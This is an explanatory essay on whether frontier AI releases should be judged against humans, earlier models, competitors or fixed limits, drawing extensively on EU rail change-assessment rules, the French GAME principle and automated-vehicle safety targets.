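# Should frontier AI releases be judged against humans, earlier models or competitors?

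## The release decision and the baselines it can use

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. Most are language models that answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks with little supervision. Before a company releases one, it has to judge whether the model is safe enough, usually by comparing it with a baseline. The baseline may be people who do the same work, the company's previous model, what competitors already offer, or the world before such systems existed. The choice of baseline can change whether the same model looks safe or dangerous. European railways have long used a comparison rule to judge new systems, and some AI risk researchers have begun to cite it.

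### What a developer decides

A developer can release a trained model in several ways. It can publish the weights, the numbers that training produced, so that anyone can run and alter the model. Or it can keep the weights on its own computers and sell access, which lets it monitor use, close accounts and make the model refuse some requests. It can also start with a small group of vetted customers and expand access later. The release decision therefore covers the model, its safeguards (refusals, monitoring, access limits, security around the weights) and the users who get access. The survey *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) likewise treats deployment as a question of whether, how and under what conditions a system becomes available.

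OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, that its GPT-6 Astra model had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. Astra was the first OpenAI model to receive that designation, which obliged the company to add stronger safeguards. Two days later, Ruberry (2026) reported in *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* that the release would come in stages.

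Companies mostly make release decisions themselves. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes how an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews one report on a model's capabilities and another on its safeguards, estimates the remaining risk, and recommends whether to deploy. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer have the final word on most releases. However, if Anthropic's case for release rests heavily on the argument that other developers' models pose the risk anyway, the board and a separate oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, must also approve.

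The law has a limited role in release decisions. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework describing their thresholds for catastrophic risk, but lets them set those thresholds themselves. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI asks signatories to explain why they are going ahead with a release. OpenAI (2026) has published a separate document to show how its practices correspond to both. In American aviation, by contrast, the regulator sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents.

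Companies also make decisions of this kind before public release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* separates research, internal deployment and external deployment, with different protections at each stage. Staff often use the most advanced models long before customers do, and Ziosi and colleagues point out that outsiders know much less about how companies approve that internal use.

### Risk, and when it is low enough

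In safety engineering, the risk of a harm is a combination of its severity and likelihood, often their product. Engineers distinguish the risk before any protective measures from the residual risk after them. A risk acceptance criterion is the rule for deciding whether the residual risk is low enough to accept.

Ziosi and colleagues give two examples from older industries. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million is broadly acceptable. Because these limits are rates, total crashes can still rise as people fly more, and total deaths can rise as operators build more plants. A cap on the yearly total for the whole industry would not allow these increases.

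Both of these are limits on absolute risk, the total likelihood and severity of harm, compared with nothing. Marginal risk is a difference:

marginal risk = risk with the new model − risk in the baseline situation

*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), explains why developers like to use marginal risk. Catastrophes are rare and depend heavily on circumstances, so nobody has good data on their absolute probability. A comparison can still be informative when both absolute figures are uncertain. However, the absolute risk can be large even when the marginal risk is small. Anthropic concedes this in its policy and promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant absolute risks, even if the model adds only a limited amount to the total.

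Few frontier developers have an aviation-style acceptance criterion. Most rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a company's own policy requires stronger safeguards. The evaluation organisation METR found such thresholds in nine of the twelve safety frameworks it compared in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The thresholds are a proxy for risk and do not measure it directly. A model that could help someone build a weapon makes harm possible, but the likelihood of that harm depends on who wants the weapon, what else they need and who is monitoring them.

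The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, describes two thresholds. A model first crosses a capability threshold, which triggers closer scrutiny and safeguards. The developer then asks whether the remaining risk is acceptable for training or deployment. Developers can use baselines at either step. For example, OpenAI's "High" threshold for biological and chemical weapons concerns the help a model gives novices beyond what they could do with the tools available in 2021.

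### Capability, behaviour and harm

"Safer than the last model" can refer to three measurements. Capability is what a model can do when someone tries hard to get the most out of it, such as finding a flaw in a bank's software. Behaviour is what it tends to do in use, including how often it makes mistakes, deceives its user or exceeds its instructions. Harm is the damage that results in the world, which depends on the model, the number of users, their intentions and everyone else's defences.

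Regulators and developers already distinguish between capabilities, propensities (tendencies to behave in some way) and risk, though unevenly. The EU Code of Practice has signatories define risk tiers in terms of capabilities, and lets them add propensities and estimates of risk. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model, has separate parts for dangerous capabilities, for safeguards and for a form of deceptive behaviour. Capability, propensity and risk need not rise or fall together. A more capable model may make fewer mistakes and still do more damage, because more people use it or because it is more useful to people who intend harm.

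### One model, several verdicts

Larch 2 is an invented model that answers medical, legal and technical questions and writes software. Its predecessor, Larch 1, makes a seriously harmful error in 4 of every 10,000 tasks, while Larch 2 does so in 2. Users give Larch 1 a million tasks a day, and the developer expects ten million a day for Larch 2, which will replace it. Serious errors would therefore rise from 400 a day to 2,000, even though the error rate halves.

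Larch 2 is also more useful to an intruder than Larch 1. In an invented trial, 100 people with no security training try to break into a practice computer network. Five succeed with Larch 1's help. With Larch 2's help, 12 succeed when its safeguards are on and 30 when the developer switches them off. The developer can compare these figures with five baselines.

- **Humans.** The reference is the error rate of specified people on the same task under stated conditions. This is closest to how an employer thinks about replacing one way of working with another. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *MARIA*, a framework for assessing such replacements, start from the same idea that a new AI system must face the process it displaces.
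- **The predecessor.** The developer compares the new model with its own earlier release, which it knows better than anyone else does.
- **Competitors' models.** The reference is what other companies already offer, with whatever safeguards they have. Here it is Rowan, an invented rival that also handles ten million tasks a day.
- **The world before AI.** The developer fixes a date before modern AI systems were available and asks what people could do with the tools of that time. The reference stays put as models improve.
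- **No baseline.** The developer, or a regulator, sets a limit on absolute risk and compares the model with that. Suppose the limit is 1,000 serious errors a day and 10 successful novices in 100.

| Larch 2 compared with | Serious errors per 10,000 tasks (Larch 2: 2) | Serious errors per day (Larch 2: 2,000) | Novices who break in, of 100 (Larch 2: 12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human professionals | 6: passes | depends on who would have done the work | no obvious reference |
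| Larch 1 | 4: passes | 400: fails | 5: fails |
| Rowan | 3: passes | 3,000: passes | 15: passes |
| The world before AI | depends on who did the work | depends on who did the work | 2: fails |
| A fixed limit | none set | 1,000: fails | 10: fails |

Larch 2 beats every available reference on errors per task, and it beats Rowan on everything. It fails against its own predecessor as soon as the developer counts total errors or help to intruders. None of these verdicts rests on a disputed fact about the model. (The table does treat all serious errors as equally severe, which real ones are not.)

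The human row has a gap because the answer depends on what would have happened without Larch 2. If professionals would have done all ten million tasks, they would have made 6,000 serious errors a day, and Larch 2 prevents 4,000 of them. If nobody would have done the tasks, Larch 2 adds 2,000 serious errors a day. A real product falls somewhere between these two cases, and the developer would have to find out where.

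The Rowan row has a similar problem. It compares two products, but marginal risk, strictly, compares two situations. If Larch 2's users are new to AI and Rowan keeps all of its own, the two models together cause 5,000 serious errors a day, up from 3,000 with Rowan alone. Williams and colleagues raise a version of this objection to the competitor baseline.

### Developers do not agree on a baseline

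Ziosi and colleagues find that developers use most of these references, but inconsistently. Some compare against human performance, others against an earlier state of the world, their own previous model or competitors' models. They worry that a shifting reference may let absolute risk rise unnoticed across the industry, and that readers cannot compare one company's "low marginal risk" with another's when each company picks its own reference. They list as an open problem how to think about risk so that results stay comparable and still capture the risk that accumulates across many developers.

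They classify that problem as a shortcoming in implementation, a category they reserve for cases where experts already agree on what to do. That seems too optimistic, because the companies' own documents use very different baselines. OpenAI's threshold for biological and chemical weapons uses the tools available in 2021. One of Anthropic's thresholds uses a hypothetical world where the best AI models are those of 2023. Google DeepMind uses a baseline without generative AI for a comparable threshold. Microsoft measures the help a model gives beyond currently available tools, including other companies' open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. A company can also use two baselines in one policy. Anthropic uses the 2023 baseline for that threshold, but compares itself with competitors when it argues that its own share of a high overall risk is small.

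*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, a 2025 workshop paper, divides baselines into pre-AI ones, which leave out modern AI systems, and post-AI ones, which include the most risk-enabling models already available. The review behind the paper found that developers often don't make clear which they mean. "Pre-AI" is a loose label, since the paper gives 2023-level technology as an example and the public was already using capable chatbots that year.

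Authors define "marginal risk" differently. The Frontier Model Forum reserves the term for comparisons with the current state of the field and treats a fixed historical standard as the alternative. Williams and colleagues also use it for comparisons with an earlier year. Their usage fits the formula above, which allows any baseline, and reserves "absolute" for cases with no baseline.

### Where the link to rail comes from

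A GovAI brief by Williams and colleagues and an Oxford-led paper by Ziosi and colleagues both connect marginal risk in AI with a French principle of transport safety called GAMAB (*globalement au moins aussi bon*, "globally at least as good"). Under this principle, a new transport system must be, taken as a whole, no more dangerous than comparable existing ones. The principle is now called GAME, with *équivalent* replacing *aussi bon*. Both works rely on the same 2017 article by Tchiehe and Gauthier. The brief mentions the parallel only in a footnote, and the paper only in one sentence of its discussion of baselines.

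Elsewhere in their paper, Ziosi and colleagues describe "globally at least equivalent", the English form of the newer name, as a way of trading one risk against another, so an operator may accept a worse risk in one place if it has reduced risk by at least as much in another. On that reading, Larch 2's lower error rate could offset the extra help it gives to intruders, provided someone could measure medical mistakes and network break-ins on one scale. Ziosi and colleagues doubt that anyone yet knows how to do that for frontier AI risks.

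## How European rail safety judges a new system against an existing one

French law applies GAME to metros, trams, secondary railways and, more recently, automated road transport such as driverless shuttles. On Europe's main-line railways, an EU regulation lets a company justify a change by comparing it with a reference system, which is one proven in use to be acceptably safe. Under both sets of rules, comparison is one of three ways to show that a risk is acceptable, and there are conditions on which systems a company may use for comparison.

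### The EU regulation

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* (2013) sets out a common method for assessing the risk of changes to the railway. It has applied since May 2015, when it replaced a 2009 version. EU countries used to have their own ways of specifying and proving safety, which the European Commission saw as an obstacle to opening the rail market. According to Dacre and Lane's *Managing change* (2017), the method therefore aims both to make change safe and to stop anyone from using safety as a "virtuous barrier" against new companies.

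The regulation makes the "proposer", the organisation that wants to make the change, responsible for most of the work. The proposer can be a train operator, a company that runs the tracks, a maintenance firm or a manufacturer. Changes can be technical, operational or organisational. In the EU Agency for Railways training slides *Regulation 402/2013 on the CSM for risk assessment and independent safety assessment*, Jovicic (2020) counts a merger of two rail companies and the outsourcing of maintenance as changes. Replacing a broken component with a working one, as the manufacturer prescribes, does not normally count as a change.

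The Commission amended the regulation in 2015, mainly to add numerical design targets. ERA's web page, *Common Safety Method for Risk Evaluation & Assessment*, still presents it as the rule that applies. Michiels and Spanhoff (2025), in *Preparatory steps towards a CSM Review*, set out the agency's case for a mandate to revise it. They would clarify the wording and perhaps extend the method, which covers changes, to everyday operations, but they propose no change to the risk assessment process. Britain kept a version after leaving the EU. According to guidance from ORR, the British rail regulator, proposers there can no longer use the relaxed criteria for assessors that the EU text allows when no other country needs to recognise the result.

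### Deciding whether a change is significant

The full process applies only to significant changes. If a change has no effect on safety, the proposer can stop there. If it has some effect, and the country has no rule of its own on the matter, the proposer decides by expert judgement whether the change is significant. Article 4(2) gives six criteria:

- failure consequence: the credible worst case if the system fails, given the safety barriers outside it;
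- novelty: what is new to the railway sector, and what is new only to the organisation making the change;
- complexity of the change;
- monitoring: the inability to monitor the change throughout its life and intervene;
- reversibility: the inability to go back to the earlier system;
- additionality: the significance of the change together with all recent safety-related changes to the same system that the proposer had judged not significant.

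The criteria have no weights or pass marks. Two competent engineers can apply them to the same change and disagree.

Additionality exists because a company could otherwise split a large change into small ones and never reach the threshold. According to a recital to the regulation, the count starts from the regulation's entry into force or from the last time the proposer applied the full process to that part of the system, whichever is later. The tenth small change can therefore trigger a full assessment even if it would not have done so alone. However, the rule only decides whether the process applies. It does not limit the total risk that the ten changes may add, and the count starts again after a full assessment.

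If the change is not significant, the proposer uses its own safety method and keeps documents that justify the decision. If it is significant, the proposer has to follow the process in Annex I of the regulation and have an independent body assess the work.

Companies have a strong incentive to find that a change is not significant. *Report on the Return of EXperience (REX)* (Jovicic, 2018), which reviewed the method on behalf of the EU agency, found that companies treated only 2 to 5% of changes as significant. They classified almost all the others as non-significant to avoid the formal process and the assessor. Their written justifications were usually very poor or missing, and different people in the same company could reach different decisions about the same change.

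The 2 to 5% figure alone is weak evidence of abuse, since most changes to a railway may really be minor. The missing justifications are stronger evidence. Only 38 of the 115 organisations surveyed replied, and 21 of those were assessment bodies, which get work when a change counts as significant. But the agency showed its draft to national safety authorities, and some that had not replied said the situation was the same in their countries. A few authorities and assessors thought the report was too lenient on the big companies.

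Many companies told the agency's respondents, in effect, that the method was a heavy and costly obligation that added nothing. Busch, Gjonnes and Tveraaen (2017) disagree in *Common safety method or best practice*, based on their experience of applying it. They kept the analysis practical and mostly qualitative, which let people other than risk specialists take part, and they found the method useful for non-significant changes too.

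### From a hazard to an acceptable risk

For a significant change, the proposer first defines the system's purpose, functions, boundaries, surroundings and existing safety measures, and states the assumptions behind the assessment. A competent team then identifies all reasonably foreseeable hazards, meaning conditions that could lead to an accident, such as a door opening while the train is moving. The proposer enters every hazard in a record that stays in use after the system goes into service.

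Some risks are so small that further safety measures would be unreasonable. The regulation calls these "broadly acceptable", and the proposer need not analyse them further. But the experts have to check that all such risks together stay below a defined proportion of the overall risk, which the regulation does not specify. This check protects against accumulation within one assessment, as additionality does across successive changes.

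For each remaining hazard the proposer chooses among three "risk acceptance principles".

A code of practice is a written set of rules, such as a technical standard. It must be relevant to the hazard and available for the assessor to inspect. It must also be widely recognised in the railway sector, or the proposer has to justify it to the assessor. If the proposer applies a suitable code correctly, the risk counts as acceptable without further analysis.

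Under the second principle, the proposer compares the new system with a reference system. Under the third, explicit risk estimation, the proposer estimates how often the hazard would cause harm and how severe that harm would be, then checks the result against criteria from EU or national law. Companies often use the third principle for complex or innovative changes.

Jovicic stresses that the three principles have no order of priority, and the assessor may not impose one. A proposer can use different principles for different hazards in the same system.

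A reference system has to meet at least four conditions, which stand in point 2.4.2 of Annex I:

1. It has proved in use to have an acceptable safety level, and would still qualify for approval in the country where the change will take place.
2. It has similar functions and interfaces to the system under assessment.
3. It operates under similar operational conditions.
4. It operates under similar environmental conditions.

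The first condition requires both a good safety record and a design the authorities would still approve, so a forty-year-old train with a spotless record is not a valid reference if they would now reject its design. The other three limit the comparison to systems that do a similar job in a similar place.

If the reference meets all four conditions, the risks it covers count as acceptable for the new system too. The proposer can then derive the new system's safety requirements from the reference's safety analyses or accident record. The comparison must produce specific requirements, such as a maximum door-closing force.

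A new system usually differs somewhere from its reference system. Point 2.4.4 then requires the proposer to show that the new system is at least as safe as the reference, using another reference system, a code of practice or explicit estimation. If the proposer can't show this, point 2.4.5 requires it to identify additional safety measures for the differences, using a code of practice or explicit estimation. The proposer therefore can't claim that a difference is harmless just because the rest of the system is familiar.

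### The design targets

The 2015 amendment added two limits for failures of technical systems. They apply when a failure could cause an accident on its own.

| Credible accident | Maximum failure frequency |
|---|---|
| Catastrophic: typically affects many people and causes multiple deaths | 10⁻⁹ per operating hour (one in a billion) |
| Critical: typically affects very few people and causes at least one death | 10⁻⁷ per operating hour (one in ten million) |

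If a fleet of 50 trains each run 5,000 hours a year, the fleet runs 250,000 hours a year. If one safety function on each train just meets the 10⁻⁷ target, the expected number of failures of that function across the fleet is 250,000 × 10⁻⁷ = 0.025 a year, or one in 40 years. At 10⁻⁹, it is one in 4,000 years.

A proposer that demonstrates the relevant frequency does not have to reduce the risk of that failure further. It must still control systematic faults, which are errors in specification, design, manufacturing, installation, operation or maintenance. One example is a programming mistake that appears whenever two signals arrive together. Engineers can estimate how often a relay wears out, but such a mistake does not occur at random, so the regulation relies on safety and quality processes to control it.

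The targets apply to electrical, electronic and programmable equipment, not to purely mechanical parts, and countries may not use them as safety targets for a whole railway. Although the targets are fixed numbers, the existing level of safety can change which target applies. A country can ask for a stricter target, through a formally notified rule, if it needs one to maintain its existing level of safety. A proposer can use a looser target for a specific hazard if it demonstrates that the existing level will not fall.

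Explicit estimates have to be robust as well. Small changes in the assumptions should not lead to significantly different safety requirements.

### What the independent assessor does

The assessor checks that the proposer has applied the process correctly and that the results are suitable. The proposer normally appoints the assessor, which can be part of the proposer's own organisation if it meets the standards for competence and independence and is accredited or officially recognised.

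The assessor does not carry out the risk assessment or advise on how to fix problems, because it would then be judging its own work. Jovicic adds that the assessor does not check whether a change is significant. National safety authorities check this by sampling decisions when they supervise a company. The proposer alone therefore decides whether a change is significant, and so whether an assessor is needed, which helps to explain the behaviour in the agency's survey.

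After its review, the assessor writes a report that lists any failures to comply, but it has no veto. The proposer decides how to take the conclusions into account and must justify and document any disagreement. The proposer then declares in writing that it has controlled all identified hazards to an acceptable level. A national safety authority can ask for additional checks only if it can demonstrate a substantial safety risk.

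Other assessors must accept the report when the system is used elsewhere, but only if the functional, operational and environmental conditions are the same and the criteria for acceptable risk are equivalent. A report on a train for flat, temperate country does not automatically cover the same train in the Alps.

### An example: a train without a guard

Marl Rail, an invented operator, wants to replace its old regional trains with new ones that run without a guard. On the old trains, the guard looks along the platform before departure. Marl worries that a closing door could trap a passenger and the train could then drag them along.

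Marl decides that the change is significant and appoints an assessor, even though it already runs trains without guards on another line. In the past three years it has also withdrawn platform staff from small stations and shortened the stops, and it judged each of those changes not significant. All of these changes, including the new one, affect how a train leaves a station safely, so Marl considers them together under the additionality criterion.

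Marl divides the problem into three hazards. The first is that a door closes on a hand or a bag without detecting it. The European standard EN 14752 covers train doors, so Marl uses it as a code of practice. It tests the doors against the standard and doesn't need to analyse this hazard further.

The second hazard is that nobody sees the trapped passenger. The old trains have a good record, but they relied on the guard, so Marl cannot use them as the reference for this hazard. It instead compares the new trains with the driver-only trains on its other line, which have the same side cameras. Those trains would still qualify for approval, and their platforms, weather and passenger numbers are similar. But one station on the new trains' route has a sharply curved platform where the driver cannot see the last door. No reference covers that platform, so Marl estimates the risk there explicitly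 and finds it too high. It adds a fixed platform camera, which lowers the estimate to an acceptable level.

The third hazard is that the train moves with a door unlocked. An electronic interlock should cut power to the motors until every door has locked. Marl concludes that an interlock failure could directly kill one passenger, which makes the accident critical. It therefore sets the target at 10⁻⁷ failures per hour. The supplier demonstrates a rate of 4 × 10⁻⁸ failures per hour and shows that it has suitable processes for finding software faults.

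Marl enters the resulting requirements in the hazard record and shows by inspection and testing that the trains meet them. The assessor reviews the whole file, and Marl signs its declaration. Throughout, Marl deals with each hazard separately and uses the old train as evidence only where it still resembles the new one. It never calculates an overall risk figure for each train to compare the two.

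### GAMAB, GAME and French law

GAMAB became known outside France through EN 50126, the European standard on the reliability and safety of railway systems. Its 1999 edition gave three examples of principles for accepting risk: GAMAB, British ALARP (keeping risks as low as reasonably practicable) and German minimum endogenous mortality, which starts from the natural death rate of young people. French law, by contrast, requires the comparison with an existing system.

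The main French text for metros and trams is Article 3 of Decree 2017-440. It requires a new system, or a modified part of an existing one, to meet an overall level of safety for passengers, staff and third parties. That level must be at least equivalent to either the existing level, taking into account developments in the state of the art, or the level comparable systems achieve, taking into account experience with them. French law has a very similar rule for automated road transport, which also refers to the traffic conditions a vehicle can reasonably expect on its route.

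STRMTG, the French state's technical service for ropeways and guided transport, publishes guides to both rules. *Principe GAME (Globalement au moins équivalent)* (2022), whose first edition appeared in 2006, covers metros, trams and secondary railways. *Principe « GAME »* (2025) covers automated road transport of passengers and goods. The guides are not binding, but a company that follows them is presumed to comply with the law.

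GAME applies to every new system and every modification, although for a small modification a company only needs an analysis showing that the safety assessment stays the same. To prove that a whole system is safe, the company has to show that each part is safe on its own and that the parts work safely together and in their surroundings.

French practice also differs from the EU regulation by setting an order of priority. Binding technical rules come first, followed by recognised standards and guides. Where no suitable standard exists, a company may compare its system with an existing one. If there is no good reference system either, or if the company prefers, it carries out a detailed risk analysis. For metros and trams, STRMTG names EN 50126 as an accepted method for this analysis. So although the principle is about equivalence with existing systems, companies will often satisfy it by meeting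 a standard, without choosing a reference system.

#### "Globally"

The word "globally" allows the trade-offs between risks that Ziosi and colleagues describe. A company can also make up for a weakness with an operating measure, such as more frequent inspections. It has to justify each trade-off, and STRMTG rules some out.

For metros and trams, STRMTG separates collective accidents, such as derailments, collisions and fires, from individual ones, such as a train dragging a passenger. A company may not offset a weakness on collective accidents with gains on individual ones. Marl could not make up for weaker brakes with its better doors, even if a calculation showed fewer expected deaths overall. STRMTG bans this because collective accidents are severe and the public is averse to them. The guide for automated road transport has no such ban, but companies that trade risks against each other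 have to consider whether society would accept the type of accident involved.

Both guides also rule out counting the safety gained when travellers switch from ordinary road transport. A new metro has to be as safe as comparable metros, even if it prevents road deaths by taking thousands of people out of cars.

#### "Equivalent"

"Equivalent" means that the new system must be at least as safe as the old one, though its design can differ. Copying the old system exactly may not be enough, because the state of the art also counts. If engineers have since learned how to detect a fault that the old system missed, the company has to deal with that difference.

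### The rules for choosing a reference

The reference determines how safe the new system has to be. The five main rules in the 2025 guide for automated road transport also appear in the 2022 guide for metros and trams: time in service, type of system, state of the art, no unsatisfactory reference, and no credit for travellers who switch. The table compares them with the EU conditions.

| | EU regulation | Metros and trams, 2022 | Automated road transport, 2025 |
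|---|---|---|---|
| Time in service | proven in use, no fixed period | at least two years with a good record | at least two years with a good record |
| Type of system | similar functions, interfaces and conditions | metro with metro, tram with tram | automated road system with automated road system |
| State of the art | reference must still qualify for approval | company treats or justifies every gap | company identifies and justifies every gap |
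| Unsatisfactory system as reference | not allowed | not allowed | not allowed |
| Credit for travellers who switch from road | no specific rule | none | none |

For metros and trams, a good record means that no accident or near-accident has revealed a safety defect. Two years is a short time for observing rare accidents. Fifty trains each running 5,000 hours a year would log half a million hours in that time, far too few to confirm a failure rate of one in a billion. The company must also supply documents on the reference system's safety and understand its design, limits and operating conditions well enough to identify every difference from the new system. For automated road transport, it must show that none of these differences reduces safety.

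The guides allow exceptions to the rule on type for functions or components that several kinds of transport share. A tram designer might use a metro's door sensor as a reference for a tram's, but could not use the whole metro as a reference for the whole tram. A company may also use different references for different parts of a system. STRMTG advises keeping the number of references low, because parts that are safe in different systems may not work safely together.

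Under the state-of-the-art rule, the company lists where current standards, technical guides and recommendations differ from those that the designers of the reference system followed. For metros and trams, it then closes each gap or asks for permission to keep it, giving reasons. For new systems and major changes, the relevant standards are those in force at the time of the preliminary safety file, so the company doesn't have to redesign the system each time a standard changes during construction. For metros and trams, STRMTG also prefers a reference system that entered service recently. The rule doesn't guarantee that each new system is safer than the last, because a company can still keep a gap if its reasons are good enough.

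STRMTG excludes unsatisfactory systems as references because equivalence to a system that is not safe enough cannot justify putting a new one into service. The reference should normally be in France or elsewhere in the EU, or in a country with equivalent rules. For automated road transport, an approved independent body evaluates the company's choice of reference, and for metros and trams the state's inspection services have to accept it.

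### Objections to judging by comparison

Most of the limits on GAME respond to problems with comparison that safety engineers have themselves pointed out.

STRMTG objects to counting the safety gains of travellers who switch from the roads, because this comparison can lower standards. Suppose a new metro is twice as dangerous as existing metros but still much safer than driving. If the company could count the gains for passengers who used to drive, it could present the new metro as an improvement. The company building the next metro could do the same, and STRMTG expects that the safety of future systems would inevitably decline. Excluding these gains prevents this, but an expensive safety requirement could then delay or stop a metro that would have saved lives on the roads. The best reply is that whether to build a metro and how safe to make it are separate decisions, and a city can count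 the lives saved on the roads when it decides whether to build.

Another objection is that if old systems were only moderately safe, comparison allows new ones to be no better. The state-of-the-art rule answers much of this, because the company has to consider what engineers have learned since the old system was built. So does the EU condition that a reference system must still qualify for approval. But both rules depend on up-to-date standards. In a field where standards develop more slowly than the technology, "state of the art" would add little to the comparison.

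Comparison also fails for new kinds of system, which have no close reference. French law accepts this for automated road transport and allows a specific safety study instead. STRMTG asks companies doing such a study to set a safety objective from the accident records of other transport systems, then make it stricter by a margin because the technology is new and the public is sensitive to accidents involving it. The new system is therefore judged against systems of a different kind, and the objective depends heavily on which ones the company chooses.

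Even familiar systems can be hard to compare because their surroundings differ. A shuttle with a good record in a business park, for example, may not be safe beside a school. STRMTG accepts that comparison with a similar system does not always make sense for judging how a tram line fits into city streets, where traffic, speeds and road users vary from place to place. For automated road transport, it requires a separate safety analysis of every route, whatever evidence the company has about the vehicle.

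"Globally at least equivalent" seems to require one safety total for the old system and one for the new. STRMTG's engineers do not think calculations alone can produce such a total for a whole metro or tram system, because too many different factors contribute to its safety. They accept calculations for individual functions, and combine them with standards, comparisons and qualitative analysis to assess the whole system. This is a reasonable way to assess a train, but the overall verdict rests partly on judgement, so an outsider cannot check it by comparing two figures.

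## The case for judging models against humans

Railway engineers compare a new train with an older one. When a machine takes over work that people have always done, such as driving a taxi or reviewing a contract, the existing system is a person, so a person is the obvious baseline.

People need work done whether or not a model is released to do it. If a city keeps robotaxis off its streets, most of the passengers will still travel, and whoever drives them may be tired or looking at a phone. In practice, society already accepts human drivers' error rate. Skeptic's *Driverless Cars and Human Error* cites federal figures of 39,254 American road deaths in 2024, yet almost nobody proposes to ban driving.

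Holding a machine to a higher standard than the person it replaces can therefore lead to more deaths. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, estimates that average human drivers would have had 841 more injury crashes than its cars did over the same 271 million miles. If regulators had kept the cars off the road until they were nearly perfect, most of those crashes would presumably have happened. Jonathan Adkins, who heads GHSA, an association of state road-safety offices, complains in its *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that Americans expected automated cars to be flawless while quietly accepting human drivers' safety record.

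The human baseline also has a practical attraction. A company can't lower it by releasing a careless product.

All of this assumes that the machine replaces a person, which is only partly true of a product like Larch 2. Where the machine does extra work, the argument has to rest on what that work is worth.

### Which human

The average driver, a careful driver, a professional and the best driver in the world set very different standards. The average includes everyone who drives drunk or sends messages at the wheel. Suppose, with invented numbers, that attentive drivers cover 90% of all distance and have 1 crash per million km, while impaired or distracted drivers cover the other 10% and have 10. The average is then

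0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9 crashes per million km.

A robotaxi with 1.3 crashes per million km crashes 32% less often than the human average, but 30% more often than an attentive driver. Switching to it makes a sober commuter less safe, but makes someone who would otherwise have driven home drunk much safer. Whether injuries fall overall depends on who switches, which a regulator cannot learn from the average alone.

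Lawmakers have mostly asked automated vehicles to do better than the average human driver. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires safety principles that aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and Britain's roads safer with these vehicles than without them. In 2017 Germany's ethics commission on automated driving chose a looser standard, under which approval is justified only if the technology promises less harm than human driving. It called this a "positive balance of risks". Under this standard, an automated car could cause a kind of accident that careful drivers never have, provided it prevented more harm elsewhere. That would be harder to defend under the British wording, though it too refers to an overall level of safety rather than to individual accidents.

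Phil Koopman, who has worked on self-driving safety for decades, also argues for using a careful and competent driver who adjusts to the context as the standard. Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* contrasts this with a standard Waymo uses in some of its testing, an imagined driver who is never impaired and always has their eyes on the danger. Waymo can compare its software with that driver in particular conflicts on the road, but it can't calculate the driver's crash rate because nobody records how many miles people drive in that state. Regulators who want a crash rate for careful drivers have the same problem, because crash databases don't separate careful drivers from careless ones.

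### How France puts a number on the careful driver

STRMTG's engineers deal with this by multiplying the average by a correction factor. Their *Guide technique relatif à la démonstration « GAME » pour les STRA* (2025) provides figures that a company can use in its safety study when its service has no close reference system.

The calculation starts with French injury accidents from 2015 to 2019, divided by the distance that vehicles travelled. Urban public transport had 2.84 × 10⁻⁸ fatal accidents per km, or one per 35 million km. STRMTG multiplies this by 0.2:

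2.84 × 10⁻⁸ × 0.2 = 5.68 × 10⁻⁹ fatal accidents per km,

which is one per 176 million km. The same factor applies to the other road types.

| Reference | Fatal accidents per km, as recorded | Target after the 0.2 correction | One fatal accident per |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorways | 1.89 × 10⁻⁹ | 3.78 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 2.6 billion km |
| National roads | 7.92 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.58 × 10⁻⁹ | 631 million km |
| Other roads | 6.31 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.26 × 10⁻⁹ | 792 million km |
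| Urban public transport | 2.84 × 10⁻⁸ | 5.68 × 10⁻⁹ | 176 million km |

The factor of 0.2 combines the standard of a careful and competent driver, which a 2022 EU regulation on automated vehicles also names as a reference, with the EU's goal of reducing road casualties. STRMTG considers the driver requirement even stronger for a transport service, because its drivers are professionals. It does not specify how much of the factor comes from the driver standard and how much from the casualty goal. The EU aims to halve road deaths this decade, so if that goal accounted for a factor of 0.5, the careful driver would account for 0.4.

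The target of one-fifth of the average French accident rate is therefore partly a political choice, because nobody derived it from the record of an actual group of drivers. This is a reasonable way to set a standard, but a company that meets it has shown that its system is safer than a careful human, by an unknown margin.

The choice of reference matters almost as much as the factor. A driverless shuttle on an ordinary city street does the work of a bus on a road used mostly by cars. If its designer uses the public transport figure, the shuttle is allowed 4.5 times as many fatal accidents per km as under the figure for "other roads". Part of the difference is presumably that buses mostly run on dense streets full of pedestrians. STRMTG lets designers combine references to match the planned service, and leaves assessors to evaluate the resulting target.

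For non-fatal accidents there is another correction. Police records miss many of them, so STRMTG multiplies the recorded rate by 2.9 for motorways and 3.4 for national and other roads before it applies the 0.2. For "other roads" the target becomes

1.07 × 10⁻⁷ × 3.4 × 0.2 = 7.3 × 10⁻⁸ injury accidents per km,

or one per 14 million km. Without the correction for missing reports, the target would be more than three times as strict, simply because human drivers do not report everything.

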